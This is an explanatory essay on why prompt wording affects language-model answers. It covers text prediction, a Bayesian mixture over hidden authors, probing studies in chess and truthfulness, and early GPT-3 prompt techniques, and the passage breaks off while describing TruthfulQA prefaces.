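# Does a better prompt get a better answer from a language model because the model predicts text?

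## What is claimed, and what could explain it?

A prompt is the text that a person gives a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to get an answer. The wording of the prompt affects the answer. Suppose one person types "why my bread not rising??" and another, with the same problem, types "I made a wholemeal loaf with 7 g of instant yeast and let it rise for an hour in a kitchen at about 18 °C. It came out dense. What is the most likely cause, and what should I change next time?"

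The two answers could differ in several ways. The careless question might get a list of every common cause of flat bread, while the careful one might get a diagnosis that the kitchen was cool and the dough needed longer to rise. One answer might contain an error that the other lacks. The answers might give the same advice in different terms, with one describing fermentation rates and the other hungry yeast. Or they might differ only in tone, with one chatty and the other formal.

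Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, once claimed in strong terms that better prompts get better answers. Willison (2024), in *Anthropic's Prompt Engineering Interactive Tutorial*, quoted its advice to remove typos from prompts because Claude is "more likely to make mistakes when you make mistakes, smarter when you sound smart". Anthropic's explanation was that Claude had been a raw text-prediction tool before its later training. There are other possible explanations, since a person would also give a better answer to a careful question, for reasons other than text prediction.

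### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that can be a word, part of a word or a single character. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token for Claude averages about 3.5 English characters. Uncommon words break into smaller tokens than common ones. A misspelling can therefore change the tokens the model receives, even if a human reader would hardly notice it.

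In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model receives passages from books, websites, computer code and much else, and predicts the token that comes next. Each time, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. This is next-token prediction. RLHF Book's *Definitions & Background* gives the formula for the probability of a whole text, a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$:

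$$P_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's internal numbers. The probability of the text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The program writes by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating.

The prompt is the text a language model starts from, and it acts through conditioning, which means it changes the probabilities the model assigns to possible continuations. *Out of One, Many* (2022) gives an example. After "Can you come", a model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one. After "Can you eat", the order reverses. The program that generates the text usually picks tokens with some randomness, so the same prompt can also produce different answers. One good answer to one careful prompt is therefore weak evidence that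 better prompts get better answers, and that claim has to be about averages.

A base model is a language model that has been trained only to predict text. It continues the text it is given, and an answer is only one possible continuation. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) gives an example from the base version of Ministral-3-8B, a small model from the French company Mistral. Given the request "List three causes of World War I.", the model continued with details typical of a homework-help website, including the names of an asker and an answerer, their user numbers and the time of posting. This is a reasonable prediction of what might follow such a sentence on the web, but it is useless as a reply to a student.

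A careful prompt alone can make a base model act as a rough assistant. If a developer formats the input as a dialogue, perhaps after several sample conversations in which an assistant replies helpfully, the most probable continuation is another helpful reply. Companies also train the model further, in a stage called post-training. The model learns from examples of good replies that people have written. Then human raters, or another AI system, compare several of its replies, and reinforcement learning makes the preferred kind more probable. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe the resulting assistant as one of the many characters that a text predictor has learned to simulate, refined by post-training. They are unsure how complete that description is, and how much of the base model's response to careless writing survives post-training is an empirical question.

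### What "better" means for a prompt and for an answer

The careful question about bread differs from the careless one in more than one way, so prompt quality needs to be divided into parts. The first is the information in the prompt, such as the flour, yeast, time and temperature. The second is its organisation and vocabulary, and the third is its spelling and grammar. The fourth is whether its contents are correct, since a prompt in perfect English can rest on a false belief or include a program with a bug. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of how non-native English affects what people get from language models, similarly divides prompt fluency into content, mechanics, vocabulary and language use. It also compares prompts with the same meaning, so that differences in wording are not confused with differences in what people asked for.

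A real prompt can have some of these parts without the others. In July 2026 Anthropic published the messages a researcher had used to steer its model Claude Mythos Preview towards a new attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the attack was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier ones. The messages were badly spelled, and one asked for the work of a "highly inteligent model as good top researcher", but they were quite clear that the aim was to find something new and worth publishing. Nobody sent the same messages with the spelling corrected, so we don't know whether the errors made the results worse, but the episode does show that careless spelling doesn't always lead to poor work.

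Answer quality also has several parts, which people often confuse: correctness, usefulness, level of sophistication and style. Telling a child "the yeast was too cold to make enough bubbles" is simpler than explaining the effect of temperature on carbon dioxide production, but it is just as correct and more useful to the child. Style can change without the others changing. Anthropic's guide for its current models, *Prompting best practices*, notes that removing formatting marks from a prompt can reduce the formatting in the answer. The reader may prefer that, but it doesn't make the answer more correct.

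The different meanings of "better" are easy to confuse, as one news report shows. Under the heading "Better prompts lead to better answers", The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* described a tight link between the education level of what users write and the "quality" of Claude's responses. The study it reported on, Anthropic (2026), made a narrower claim, that the education level of responses tends to match that of the user's input. It measured both by the number of years of schooling a reader would need to understand the text. A response that takes more schooling to understand is not necessarily more accurate or more useful.

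Ratings do not solve this problem. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) points out that the judged quality of responses to a prompt depends on the responding models, the difficulty of the task and the judge. If elaborate prompts only make answers more elaborate, a judge with a preference for elaborate prose will still rate those answers as better.

### Five explanations

According to the information explanation, which is the simplest, better prompts work because they make it clearer what the user wants, as they would for a human reader. Anthropic's current guide gives this explanation. It compares Claude to a brilliant new employee who lacks context, and suggests showing the prompt to a colleague who knows little about the task; if the colleague would be confused, Claude will be too. One of its examples replaces a bare ban on ellipses with the reason that a speech program will read the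 response aloud and can't pronounce them. This explanation doesn't depend on how the model learned, and it implies that once the meaning is clear, further polish should make no difference.

On the text-prediction explanation, better prompts work because they are evidence of a kind of document or author whose continuation would be good. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, drew the consequence for Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. They expected it to complete confused code with confused code and insecure code with insecure code, whatever its ability to write something better. The last point matters most. The model has the ability, and the prompt makes a poor continuation the more probable one. Praise can work in the same way in the other direction. Arram Sabeti, in *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact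 Output Quality*, put different lines above the same invented title and author. One was "Here is an award winning short story:" and another "I wrote this short story plz enjoy:". Neither line has anything to do with the plot, but each belongs to a different sort of page. (Why good text should make good text more probable takes some working out in terms of probability.)

The input-damage explanation is that errors or unfamiliar wording make the input harder for the model to process, so the model fails at something it could have done with a cleaner input. *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* proposes a related hypothesis, that a prompt performs better the more familiar its language is to the model. The paper measures familiarity by perplexity, which is high when the model assigns low probability to the tokens of a text.

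Input damage and text prediction are easy to confuse because either could explain why a badly written prompt gets a worse answer. Text that is bad but familiar, or good but unfamiliar, can help distinguish them. "I could of done it" is a very common mistake, so it is easy to process, but it is also a sign of a careless writer. A clause from an eighteenth-century deed is correct but may be hard to process. Chen and colleagues faced this problem with buggy code, since a model might do worse after bugs simply because they made the input harder to process. They thought this was unlikely to be a large factor, because public code contains plenty of poor work and they had chosen common bugs, such as counting one step too many.

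The adaptation explanation applies only to assistants. They fit their answers to what they infer about the user's level and needs, because post-training rewarded this. If raters prefer plain answers for plain questions and technical answers for technical ones, the model will learn to give both, and a user who writes simply will get simpler answers. This may help the user, but if raters prefer agreement to correction, the model will learn to agree, and may confirm a user's false belief.

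All four of these are about what a prompt does to an answer. The selection explanation is that people who write better prompts also bring different tasks and follow up differently, so the prompt need not cause the correlation. Anthropic's study found that the use of Claude for coursework was highest in the countries with the lowest GDP per head, while personal use was highest in rich ones, so comparing prompts and answers between such countries partly means comparing coursework with personal tasks. People also change their prompts to suit the model they have. MIT Sloan's *Study: Generative AI results depend on user prompts as much as models* describes users who adapted their instructions to take advantage of a more advanced system. In records of ordinary use, that habit would make good prompts and good results rise together even if the model caused all of the improvement.

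### What each explanation predicts

Four tests can help distinguish the explanations. In each, the experimenter keeps the task the same and changes one thing. The first test adds praise or an expert label but no information. For example, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compares "You are a world-class essayist" with "You are a skilled essayist". The second adds spelling errors that don't change the meaning, the third puts mistakes in the text the model reads before the task, and the fourth tells the model who is asking.

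| Explanation | Praise or expert label | Spelling errors, same meaning | Mistakes in the context | Who is asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | No change | No change | Worse only where the answer has to rely on the mistake | Better fit where the person's situation bears on the task |
| Text prediction | Better, if such labels go with good text in the training data | Worse, because errors suggest a careless author | More mistakes, even in work that does not depend on the earlier ones | Shift towards text that usually goes with such a person, errors included |
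| Input damage | No change | Worse, most of all with many or unusual errors | Little change if the mistakes are of a familiar kind | No change |
| Adaptation | Little change, because the label does not describe the user | Simpler or more casual, but about as correct | More explanation, or agreement if training rewarded it | Different level and detail, but about as correct |
| Selection | No change | No change | No change | No change |

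The selection row has the same entry throughout because selection can't affect a controlled test, where the task is the same each time and nobody follows up. If a link between prompts and answers appears in records of ordinary use but in none of the four tests, selection is the likely reason.

The tests separate the explanations less cleanly than the table suggests. "World-class" adds no facts about the essay, but it may still indicate that the user wants ambitious work rather than a quick draft, so the information explanation could also account for a gain from the label. The asker's identity is often information too. A nurse and a patient who ask about the same drug need different answers, as any competent human would recognize. Correctness separates the explanations here. If the patient's answer is shorter and plainer but just as accurate, adaptation or information can account for it. If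 it contains more errors, text prediction becomes the better explanation, though a model that has learned to please can also produce errors when the user's wording encourages them.

The explanations can all hold at once. The careful question about bread gives more facts, reads like a message on a well-run baking forum, breaks into ordinary tokens and suggests a user who wants detail. It may also come from someone who will write back with the oven temperature. The question is how much each contributes, and the answer may differ between correctness and style, and between base models and assistants. A base model has had no post-training, so if spelling errors alone make its answers worse, adaptation learned in post-training cannot be the reason.

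## Why would a text predictor continue good text with good text?

A detailed question on a specialist forum often gets an informed reply, while a one-line plea on a general message board often gets guesses. If the training text is full of such pairs, a program that predicts text well has to reproduce the difference. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models judge sources, points out that models learn from text with no record of where it came from, so they have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. A model that uses these features will predict the next token more accurately than one that ignores them.

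### A sum over hidden authors

Suppose that every text comes from one of several kinds of author. The probability of an answer, given a prompt, is then

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{k} P(k \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, k)$$

Here $q$ is the prompt, $a$ is a possible answer and $k$ is a kind of author. $P(k \mid q)$ is the probability that the text comes from an author of kind $k$, given the prompt. $P(a \mid q, k)$ is the probability that such an author would continue the prompt with $a$. We multiply these two probabilities for each kind of author, and $\sum_k$ means that we add up the results. The kind of author is hidden, because the model is given only the text.

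The weights $P(k \mid q)$ come from Bayes' rule:

$$P(k \mid q) = \frac{P(q \mid k)\, P(k)}{\sum_{j} P(q \mid j)\, P(j)}$$

$P(k)$ is the prior, the probability of that kind of author before we look at the prompt. $P(q \mid k)$ is how likely such an author is to write this prompt. The denominator adds up the same product for every kind of author $j$, which makes the weights sum to 1.

Take a case with two kinds of author. Careful authors have a prior of 0.3 and are right 90% of the time. Careless authors have a prior of 0.7 and are right 50% of the time. If the prompt gives no hint of its author, the weights are simply the priors, and the chance of a right answer is

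$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.62$$

Now suppose that a careful author is four times as likely as a careless one to write the prompt, perhaps because it uses the right technical terms. The weight on careful authors rises to

$$\frac{4 \times 0.3}{4 \times 0.3 + 1 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

and the chance of a right answer rises to $0.63 \times 0.9 + 0.37 \times 0.5$, or about 75%. If a careless author is four times as likely to write the prompt, the weight on careful authors drops to about 0.10 and the accuracy to about 54%. The model knows the same things in all three cases, but draws more or less of its prediction from the authors who tend to be right.

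The size of the effect depends on how much careful and careless writers differ in accuracy. If both were right 70% of the time, polishing the prompt wouldn't change the accuracy of the answer, though it might well change the style. The text-prediction explanation therefore implies large effects on questions that careless writers often get wrong, and almost none on questions that nearly everyone gets right, such as the capital of France.

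The example assumes that the program picks its answer at random, according to the probabilities. Developers can instead make it take the most probable answer every time. If the percentages above hold for each question, the right answer has a probability of more than half in all three cases, so this program would always be right, whatever the prompt. The prompt would matter only where careless authors mostly give the same wrong answer, as they do with popular myths.

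The formula is a rule of probability, and it holds however we sort authors. To explain why better prompts get better answers, we also need two premises about the world. The first is that good questions come before good answers in the training text more often than bad questions do. The second is that models have learned to detect the difference between good and bad questions and use it.

### Authors, situations and tasks

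*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argued that a model infers some of the beliefs and goals of whoever probably wrote the text so far, and that these inferences affect what it writes. Andreas illustrated this with a made-up encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of claims, a third believe another set, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each of the 10,000 articles is a list of ten claims by a single unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network to predict this text and then examined its internal numbers halfway through articles it hadn't been trained on. A simple classifier identified the kind of author from these numbers 98% of the time. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for one kind of author, 89% of what it generated fitted that kind.

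Andreas also describes an experiment with more realistic text than lists of claims. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. The training data didn't include the star ratings, but one of the network's internal numbers predicted with 92% accuracy whether a rating was positive or negative. Fixing that number at a high value made the network write favourable reviews, and fixing it at a low value made it write unfavourable ones.

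A model may infer more from a prompt than what kind of author wrote it. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) find it implausible that capable models simulate only one writer at a time, because what people write depends so much on their surroundings. They compare the training data to the view through a camera that shows only the parts of the world that somebody wrote about, posted and collected. Given a prompt, the model infers which states of the world would probably have produced that text, and predicts what else the camera would show.

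The person who asks a question is usually not the person who answers it. A careful question can suggest the sort of website where careful people reply, though it can't show that the reply comes from a careful person. It is therefore safer to read $k$ as a kind of document, with its author, readers and place of publication. On this view, a stronger model won't necessarily write better after every prompt. Training rewards it for realistic predictions, so it should also get better at predicting what a confused person would write.

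The same sum had appeared a little earlier in work on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt that states Albert Einstein's nationality, then Mahatma Gandhi's, and breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, gives "Polish" the highest probability. The paper's hidden variable is a "concept", such as the pattern of a short biography, where a nationality tends to follow a name.

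They prove that as the number of examples grows, the model's most probable answer becomes the best one for the concept that the examples share. Call that concept $\theta^*$ and any rival $\theta$. After $n$ examples, the prompt has multiplied the weight on $\theta$, relative to $\theta^*$, by $\exp(n\, r_n(\theta))$, where

$$r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{P(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{P(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)}$$

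If $r_n(\theta)$ settles at a negative number, this factor shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate, and only $\theta^*$ is left in the sum. This is the same step as in the example of careful and careless authors, repeated many times. In that example, two independent signs of care, each four times as likely from a careful author, would raise the weight on careful authors to 0.87, and three would raise it to 0.96.

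The proof depends on strong assumptions. The model has to match the probabilities of its training text exactly. Each training document has to come from a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that moves between unseen states and produces a token at each one. The concept that the examples share has to occur in training. The examples also have to distinguish the concepts well enough to outweigh the odd joins between examples, since in real biographies "German" is rarely followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues state this last condition using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Its sum over the tokens of one example has to exceed the error that the joins introduce.

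They also trained small models on artificial text with five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. The effect disappeared when the training text had only one concept, or when its tokens followed one another at random, so it depended on the hidden structure in the data. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes later work that relaxes the theorem's assumptions. But the theorem is about recognising a task, and it covers spelling or care only if those differ between concepts in the training text.

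### Do good questions get good answers?

Question-and-answer sites are a good place to test the premise about the data, because readers vote on both questions and answers. Yao, Akoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Want a Good Answer?*, studied 1.8 million answered questions on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, and the 3.6 million answers that arrived within a day. They measured a post's quality by its score, meaning its up-votes minus its down-votes. A question's score had a correlation of 0.45 with the average score of its answers and 0.74 with the score of its best answer, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

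Most posts on the site have scores near zero. When Yao and colleagues removed many of these at random to balance the data, the correlation between a question's score and the average score of its answers fell to 0.23. But about 48% of answers to questions with scores above 100 scored above 10 themselves, compared with 0.2% of answers to questions with a score of 0. For questions with negative scores, the figure was about 1%. Yao and colleagues think this is probably because some of these answers pointed out what was wrong with the question.

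Votes are a doubtful measure of quality, though. A page with thousands of visitors will collect votes for both its question and its answers, even if neither is better than those on a page with few visitors. Sha, Shi and Haller (2020) found in *How question quality drives Web performance in community question answering sites* that, on one of the largest sites of this kind, a question's popularity and features of the asker could drive page views more than the question's text or difficulty. The correlation of 0.74 is also weaker evidence because popular questions probably get more answers, and the best of twenty answers will tend to be better than the best of two.

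A text predictor can use any regularity, whatever its cause, so some of this matters less for prediction than for learning how to ask. If experts choose interesting questions, and people with interesting questions happen to write well, a model can learn to predict expert answers after good writing, even if better writing would not have attracted any experts. But the regularity has to connect the words of the question with the words of the answer, and extra votes from extra visitors don't change those words.

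*Identifying Unclear Questions in Community Question Answering Websites* (2019) cites an earlier study of Stack Overflow in which lack of clarity and missing information were among the top five reasons questions went unanswered. This fits the information explanation at least as well, since nobody can fix a program without knowing what it is supposed to do. So the data premise has some support, but it comes from votes. A better test would take the same problem, worded well and badly, and count how many of the replies to each version were correct.

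### Can a model tell how competent an author is?

The clearest evidence on the other premise comes from chess, where ratings measure competence. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small models only to predict the next character in lists of moves from 16 million games on the website Lichess. The training data did not include the players' ratings. Karvonen then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier whose input is a model's internal numbers, to tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model, compared with 69.3% on an untrained model of the same design.

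A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether the larger model used its information about player skill, Karvonen calculated how its internal numbers differ between strong and weak players, then shifted them toward the strong players' side during games against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish. From the normal starting position, this raised the model's win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3%. When the games began with 20 random moves, it raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%.

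Karvonen suggests that a game with 20 random moves looks like a game between weak players, so the model predicts weak moves. The push contained no information about the position on the board, so the model must have been able to play better than it did. But the push recovered only about half of the loss, and some of the rest could have occurred because random positions are unfamiliar to the model.

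Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined in *Playing Dumb* what happens to a model's knowledge when it plays badly. They used Maia-2, which takes a rating as input and predicts the moves of human players at that rating, so it doesn't have to infer skill. They chose positions where it blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate, and this hardly changed with the rating. Retraining only the last layer, which turns the internal numbers into moves, raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. This retraining used the best moves as targets, so it did teach the last layer something. But the rest of the network must have kept most of what a stronger player needs, even when set to imitate a beginner.

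Competence is harder to measure in prose. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) studied truthfulness. They propose that truthful sources share features, such as a formal style, and that models learn to group these sources together. They gave Alpaca, an early post-trained model, questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. They then used probes to predict whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful, based on its internal numbers after it had processed the question but before it had written anything. The best probe had an F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed cases, of about 65%. This was better than chance, and the score improved as Alpaca processed more of the question.

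The result is modest, and a guess about the author is only one way to explain it. Joshi and colleagues think the probe probably detects style or a false assumption in the question. Topic can't fully explain the result, because the probe beat chance in five of the six largest categories. But the probe could also be detecting how hard a question is. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions and found that they could also predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly on other tests of knowledge. This worked in three families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. A probe that detected whether the model knew the answer would produce such a result even if the model had inferred nothing about who was asking.

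Joshi and colleagues found stronger evidence by training Alpaca further. After training on truthful answers, its truthfulness on unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%, while training on untruthful answers cut it to 10%. Learning that blood type doesn't affect personality can't teach a model anything about the climate, so the training seems to have moved Alpaca towards a kind of source that is truthful, or untruthful, in general. Training on ordinary trivia questions brought no such improvement. Joshi and colleagues note that part of the gain may have a simpler explanation, because "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA and a model can learn that quickly.

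They then built an artificial world of arithmetic in which some "agents" mostly use the true meanings of the operators and others mostly use false ones. A model trained on text from this world could extend an agent's truthfulness to an operator it had never seen that agent use. It did so consistently only if some agents in the training text were truthful across all the operators, and not if each agent was right about different ones. Probes could also recover both the true and the false answer from the model's last layer, whichever agent it was imitating. The model seems to have computed both answers and then picked one, much as Maia-2 kept its knowledge of chess while it blundered.

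*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that the strongest models can name the author of a single text, and do so more often for authors they are familiar with. But recognizing an author is different from judging the author's competence, and a probe meant to measure competence can measure something else. The probes for writers' language proficiency in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tended to detect the language and topic of the text. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) builds a measure of expertise from sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and "I'm just starting to learn about this topic," so the measure may track what people claim about themselves more than how well they write.

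Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined four influential probing studies, including one on user demographics, and compared each study's results with what the input text alone could predict. Some of the claims held up, while the text largely explained others. A model can rely on surface wording and still fit the text-prediction explanation, since wording is all the evidence it has. But the explanation also requires the model to use that evidence to choose between better and worse answers, and Karvonen's chess games show this more convincingly than any of the probes on prose.

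### What conditioning can't do

A model that predicts text gives the typical continuation, which may be far from the best one it could write. Hubinger and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3.5 only the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend). The model wrote that there was no single solution, which is a sensible prediction because documents with such titles rarely contain a full solution. When the researchers presented the same heading as a technical report from ARC, a research organisation, the model wrote as if setting out a full solution. These were single samples from a post-trained model, so they illustrate the point more than they prove it.

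Hubinger and colleagues could not tell whether the second text was the model's best attempt or an imitation of a report that claims success. This problem is general, because a prompt can condition a model only on text that usually comes with correct answers, not on the correctness of the answer itself. Very strong claims of quality may even make good text less likely. Hubinger and colleagues note that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could be the title of a serious book or of an April Fools' joke.

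In the example with two kinds of author, no prompt can raise accuracy above 90%, because careful authors are wrong 10% of the time. To do better, a user would have to write a prompt that suggests a rarer, more accurate kind of author, using text that merely careful authors would be unlikely to write.

Good writing can also contain a false belief. The question "Given the well-established link between sugar and hyperactivity in children, what daily limit would you suggest on school days?" is clear and polite, but the link is a myth. Suppose careful authors are four times as likely as careless ones to write this well, and careless authors are four times as likely as careful ones to believe the myth. If writing quality and belief in the myth are independent within each group, the two signs cancel out and the accuracy returns to 62%. It could be even lower for this question, because someone who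 believes the myth is likely to repeat it in the answer. In a more extreme example from Andreas, a text begins to set out the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient, and a good predictor then has to infer what else a person who believes this would say.

A prompt also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. The term $P(a \mid q, k)$ is the model's own estimate of what such an author would write. If a model has never learned the melting point of some alloy, a prompt that sounds like a metallurgist may get a precise figure in a metallurgist's style, but the figure may be wrong. Andreas reports that on TruthfulQA, a prompt that attributed the answers to a thoughtful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful ones from about 38% to 58%. Andreas attributes the remaining wrong answers partly to gaps in the models' knowledge. Xie and colleagues found that, in their artificial text, examples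 in the prompt failed to teach the model any concept that was absent from its training.

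## How did users of base models get better text out of them?

In mid-2020, OpenAI began letting outsiders use GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters and no post-training. Until then, people had usually adapted a language model to a particular job by training it further on examples of that job, but GPT-3's first users couldn't do this. They could change only the prompt and a few settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. Most people now use assistants instead, but the experience of these early users shows how a raw text predictor responds to good and bad writing.

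### Four introductions to one story

The "award winning" and "plz enjoy" lines were two of four prompts that Sabeti tried. The others were the neutral "Here is a short story:" and a line that attributed the story to a source Sabeti expected to produce the worst writing. Sabeti ran each prompt until it had produced five stories, then published all 20. This took 24 attempts because four of them produced something else, such as a summary or a copyright notice.

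After the "award winning" line, a crowd in one story gathers "like pilgrims at an altar" to see a ship. After "plz enjoy", one narrator gives the time of a great event as "one hour after two hours before sunset". After the fourth line, some children dig up cockroaches that live "undergound", and their parents call the scientists. Sabeti reported that the results matched the expected order.

The groups overlap in quality, though. One of the "plz enjoy" stories opens quite competently, with creatures boring up through the planet's crust, and one of the "award winning" ones rambles about horror and insanity. Sabeti also knew which prompt had produced each story when judging them, and had only five stories per prompt. The demonstration illustrates the text-prediction explanation well, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

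### Why a failed prompt proves little

Sabeti concluded that when GPT-3 fails at a task, the failure proves only that the prompt didn't work. Gwern Branwen, a writer who began testing GPT-3 in June 2020, argued the same point at length. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes Branwen's experiments as the most comprehensive survey of the model's abilities.

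If a model solves a problem and luck can't explain it, the model has the ability. But a failure may come from an unclear prompt, too few examples, too much randomness, or tokens that hide the letters or digits the task depends on, rather than from a lack of ability. Branwen therefore asked whether any prompt works. For example, the critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had used AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a modified version of GPT-3, to look for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them.

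Taken strictly, the argument makes it impossible to show that a model can't do something, since there is always another prompt to try. Trying many prompts can also make a model look more capable than it is. If someone tries a hundred prompts on a yes-or-no question, many will produce the right answer by chance, and some may give the answer away. A fairer test is to choose a prompt using some questions and then try it on new ones.

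The probabilities a model gives to the possible answers can also help show whether it lacks an ability. Branwen gave GPT-3 a task where the answer was 0 or 1, depending on whether a count was odd or even, and added more and more solved examples. The probabilities of the two answers stayed at almost exactly 50:50. This is much better evidence of a missing ability than a single wrong answer, though it covers only one way of posing the task.

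### Turning a request into an unfinished document

Branwen advised users to imagine that a person had already written the text they wanted, and to ask how its first few sentences would sound. Reynolds and McDonell explain that a plain request often isn't enough because a base model's probabilities cover all the ways anyone might continue the text. A good prompt therefore has to be inconsistent with the continuations the user doesn't want.

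They illustrate this with the instruction "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. GPT-3 most often fails by writing another French sentence, as if the passage to translate continued. Adding a line break after the sentence or changing the instruction to "Translate this French sentence to English" makes this less likely. The most reliable fix is to put "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it, because hardly anything except a translation can follow.

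The same approach works for open questions. Take "why my bread not rising??" from the start. On the web, the next line could easily be another complaint about bread, a joke or somebody's signature. To get a diagnosis, the user has to write the beginning of a document in which a diagnosis comes next. A finished version might look like this:

> **The Baker's Fault-Finder**
>
> by Ruth Calder, who taught professional bakers for twenty years
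>
> **The loaf spreads sideways.** The dough has probably risen for too long. Press it with a floured finger before baking. If the dent stays, shorten the final rise next time.
>
> **The loaf is dense.** A reader used wholemeal flour and 7 g of instant yeast, and let the dough rise for an hour in a kitchen at about 18 °C. The most likely cause is

The title marks the text as a fault-finding guide, where causes and remedies follow problems, whereas almost anything can follow a problem on a message board. The byline names a competent author, which gives people who know about bread more weight in the sum over hidden authors.

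The entry on spreading loaves is the high-quality opening. It sets the length and tone for the entries that follow, and it has to be correct, because a guide with one wrong entry probably has others. Branwen found that an opening like this is sometimes necessary. When asked for literary parodies, GPT-3 kept switching to one-line reviews of famous novels until Branwen wrote the first two or three sentences of a parody for it to continue.

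The next entry describes the user's problem, with the details a baker would need. The text then stops mid-sentence, where the answer should begin. If it stopped after the byline, the model might write a foreword or a list of chapters. The user also has to tell the program when to stop, for instance at the next heading, or the model will go on to write entries about other loaves.

The parts of this preface help for different reasons. The details about flour, yeast and temperature would help a human expert just as much, so they fit the information explanation. The unfinished sentence mainly gets the model to answer at all. We need the text-prediction explanation only for the byline and the quality of the sample entry. If the full preface gets a better answer than the bare question, that comparison can't show which parts improved the answer.

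OpenAI's *How to work with large language models* also suggests asking for output as if an expert had written it, or for high-quality output, because this can lead the model to write the sort of answer it predicts an expert would give. The guide includes no measurements, but Reynolds and McDonell had tested a prompt of this kind.

### Did examples teach GPT-3 its tasks?

Reynolds and McDonell argued that solved examples in a prompt often help GPT-3 locate a task it has already learned. OpenAI's researchers had presented the model as learning the task from the examples themselves. But ten pairs of sentences are too few to learn French from, so a model that translates well after seeing them must have learned the language earlier.

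They tested this on translation from French to English and measured quality by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches one by a human. On Curie, a medium-sized version of GPT-3, OpenAI's prompt format scored 18.7 without examples and 27.9 with ten. The bare labels "French:" and "English:" scored 33.3 without examples and 33.4 with ten.

Adding a single example to the labels lowered the score to 27.6. Reynolds and McDonell found in the output that GPT-3 treated the example as part of a continuing story, so content from the example appeared in the translation.

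Reynolds and McDonell's case is weaker on Babbage, a smaller version, where the labels alone scored 23.5 and OpenAI's format with ten examples scored 25.1. OpenAI had reported 38.3 with 64 examples, for a model that was probably the same size as Curie, and none of the new prompts reached that. Reynolds and McDonell couldn't repeat that test, and their scores for OpenAI's other prompts were mostly lower than the published ones. The results, which cover only one pair of languages, show that ten examples can be unnecessary, but not that the model never learns from examples.

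In many of its failures without examples, GPT-3 didn't attempt a translation. It wrote another French sentence, or a row of underscores as if for a student to fill in. Reynolds and McDonell suspected that excluding these cases would bring the scores for prompts with no examples and with 64 examples much closer together. On this view, much of the benefit of a better prompt came from getting the model to attempt the task rather than from improving its translations.

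The expert preface gave mixed results. The prompt introduced the French phrase and then continued, "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:". This wording describes the author as an expert and the answer as correct before the model writes it. The prompt scored 32.9 on Curie, slightly below the plain labels, and 26.5 on Babbage, three points above them. The two prompts also differ in layout, so the praise may not have contributed even to the gain on Babbage.

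### A professor and a conspiracy theorist

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, measured how several prefaces affected correctness on a test of 817 questions about popular misconceptions. The default preface was a list of six questions with sensible answers, including one about how a telescope works. The "helpful" preface put a short introduction before the same six, in which a Professor Smith had instructions to take each question literally, research it carefully, avoid common myths and reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The "harmful" preface had three answers in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, one of which recommended crystals and energy healing as the best way to feel better.

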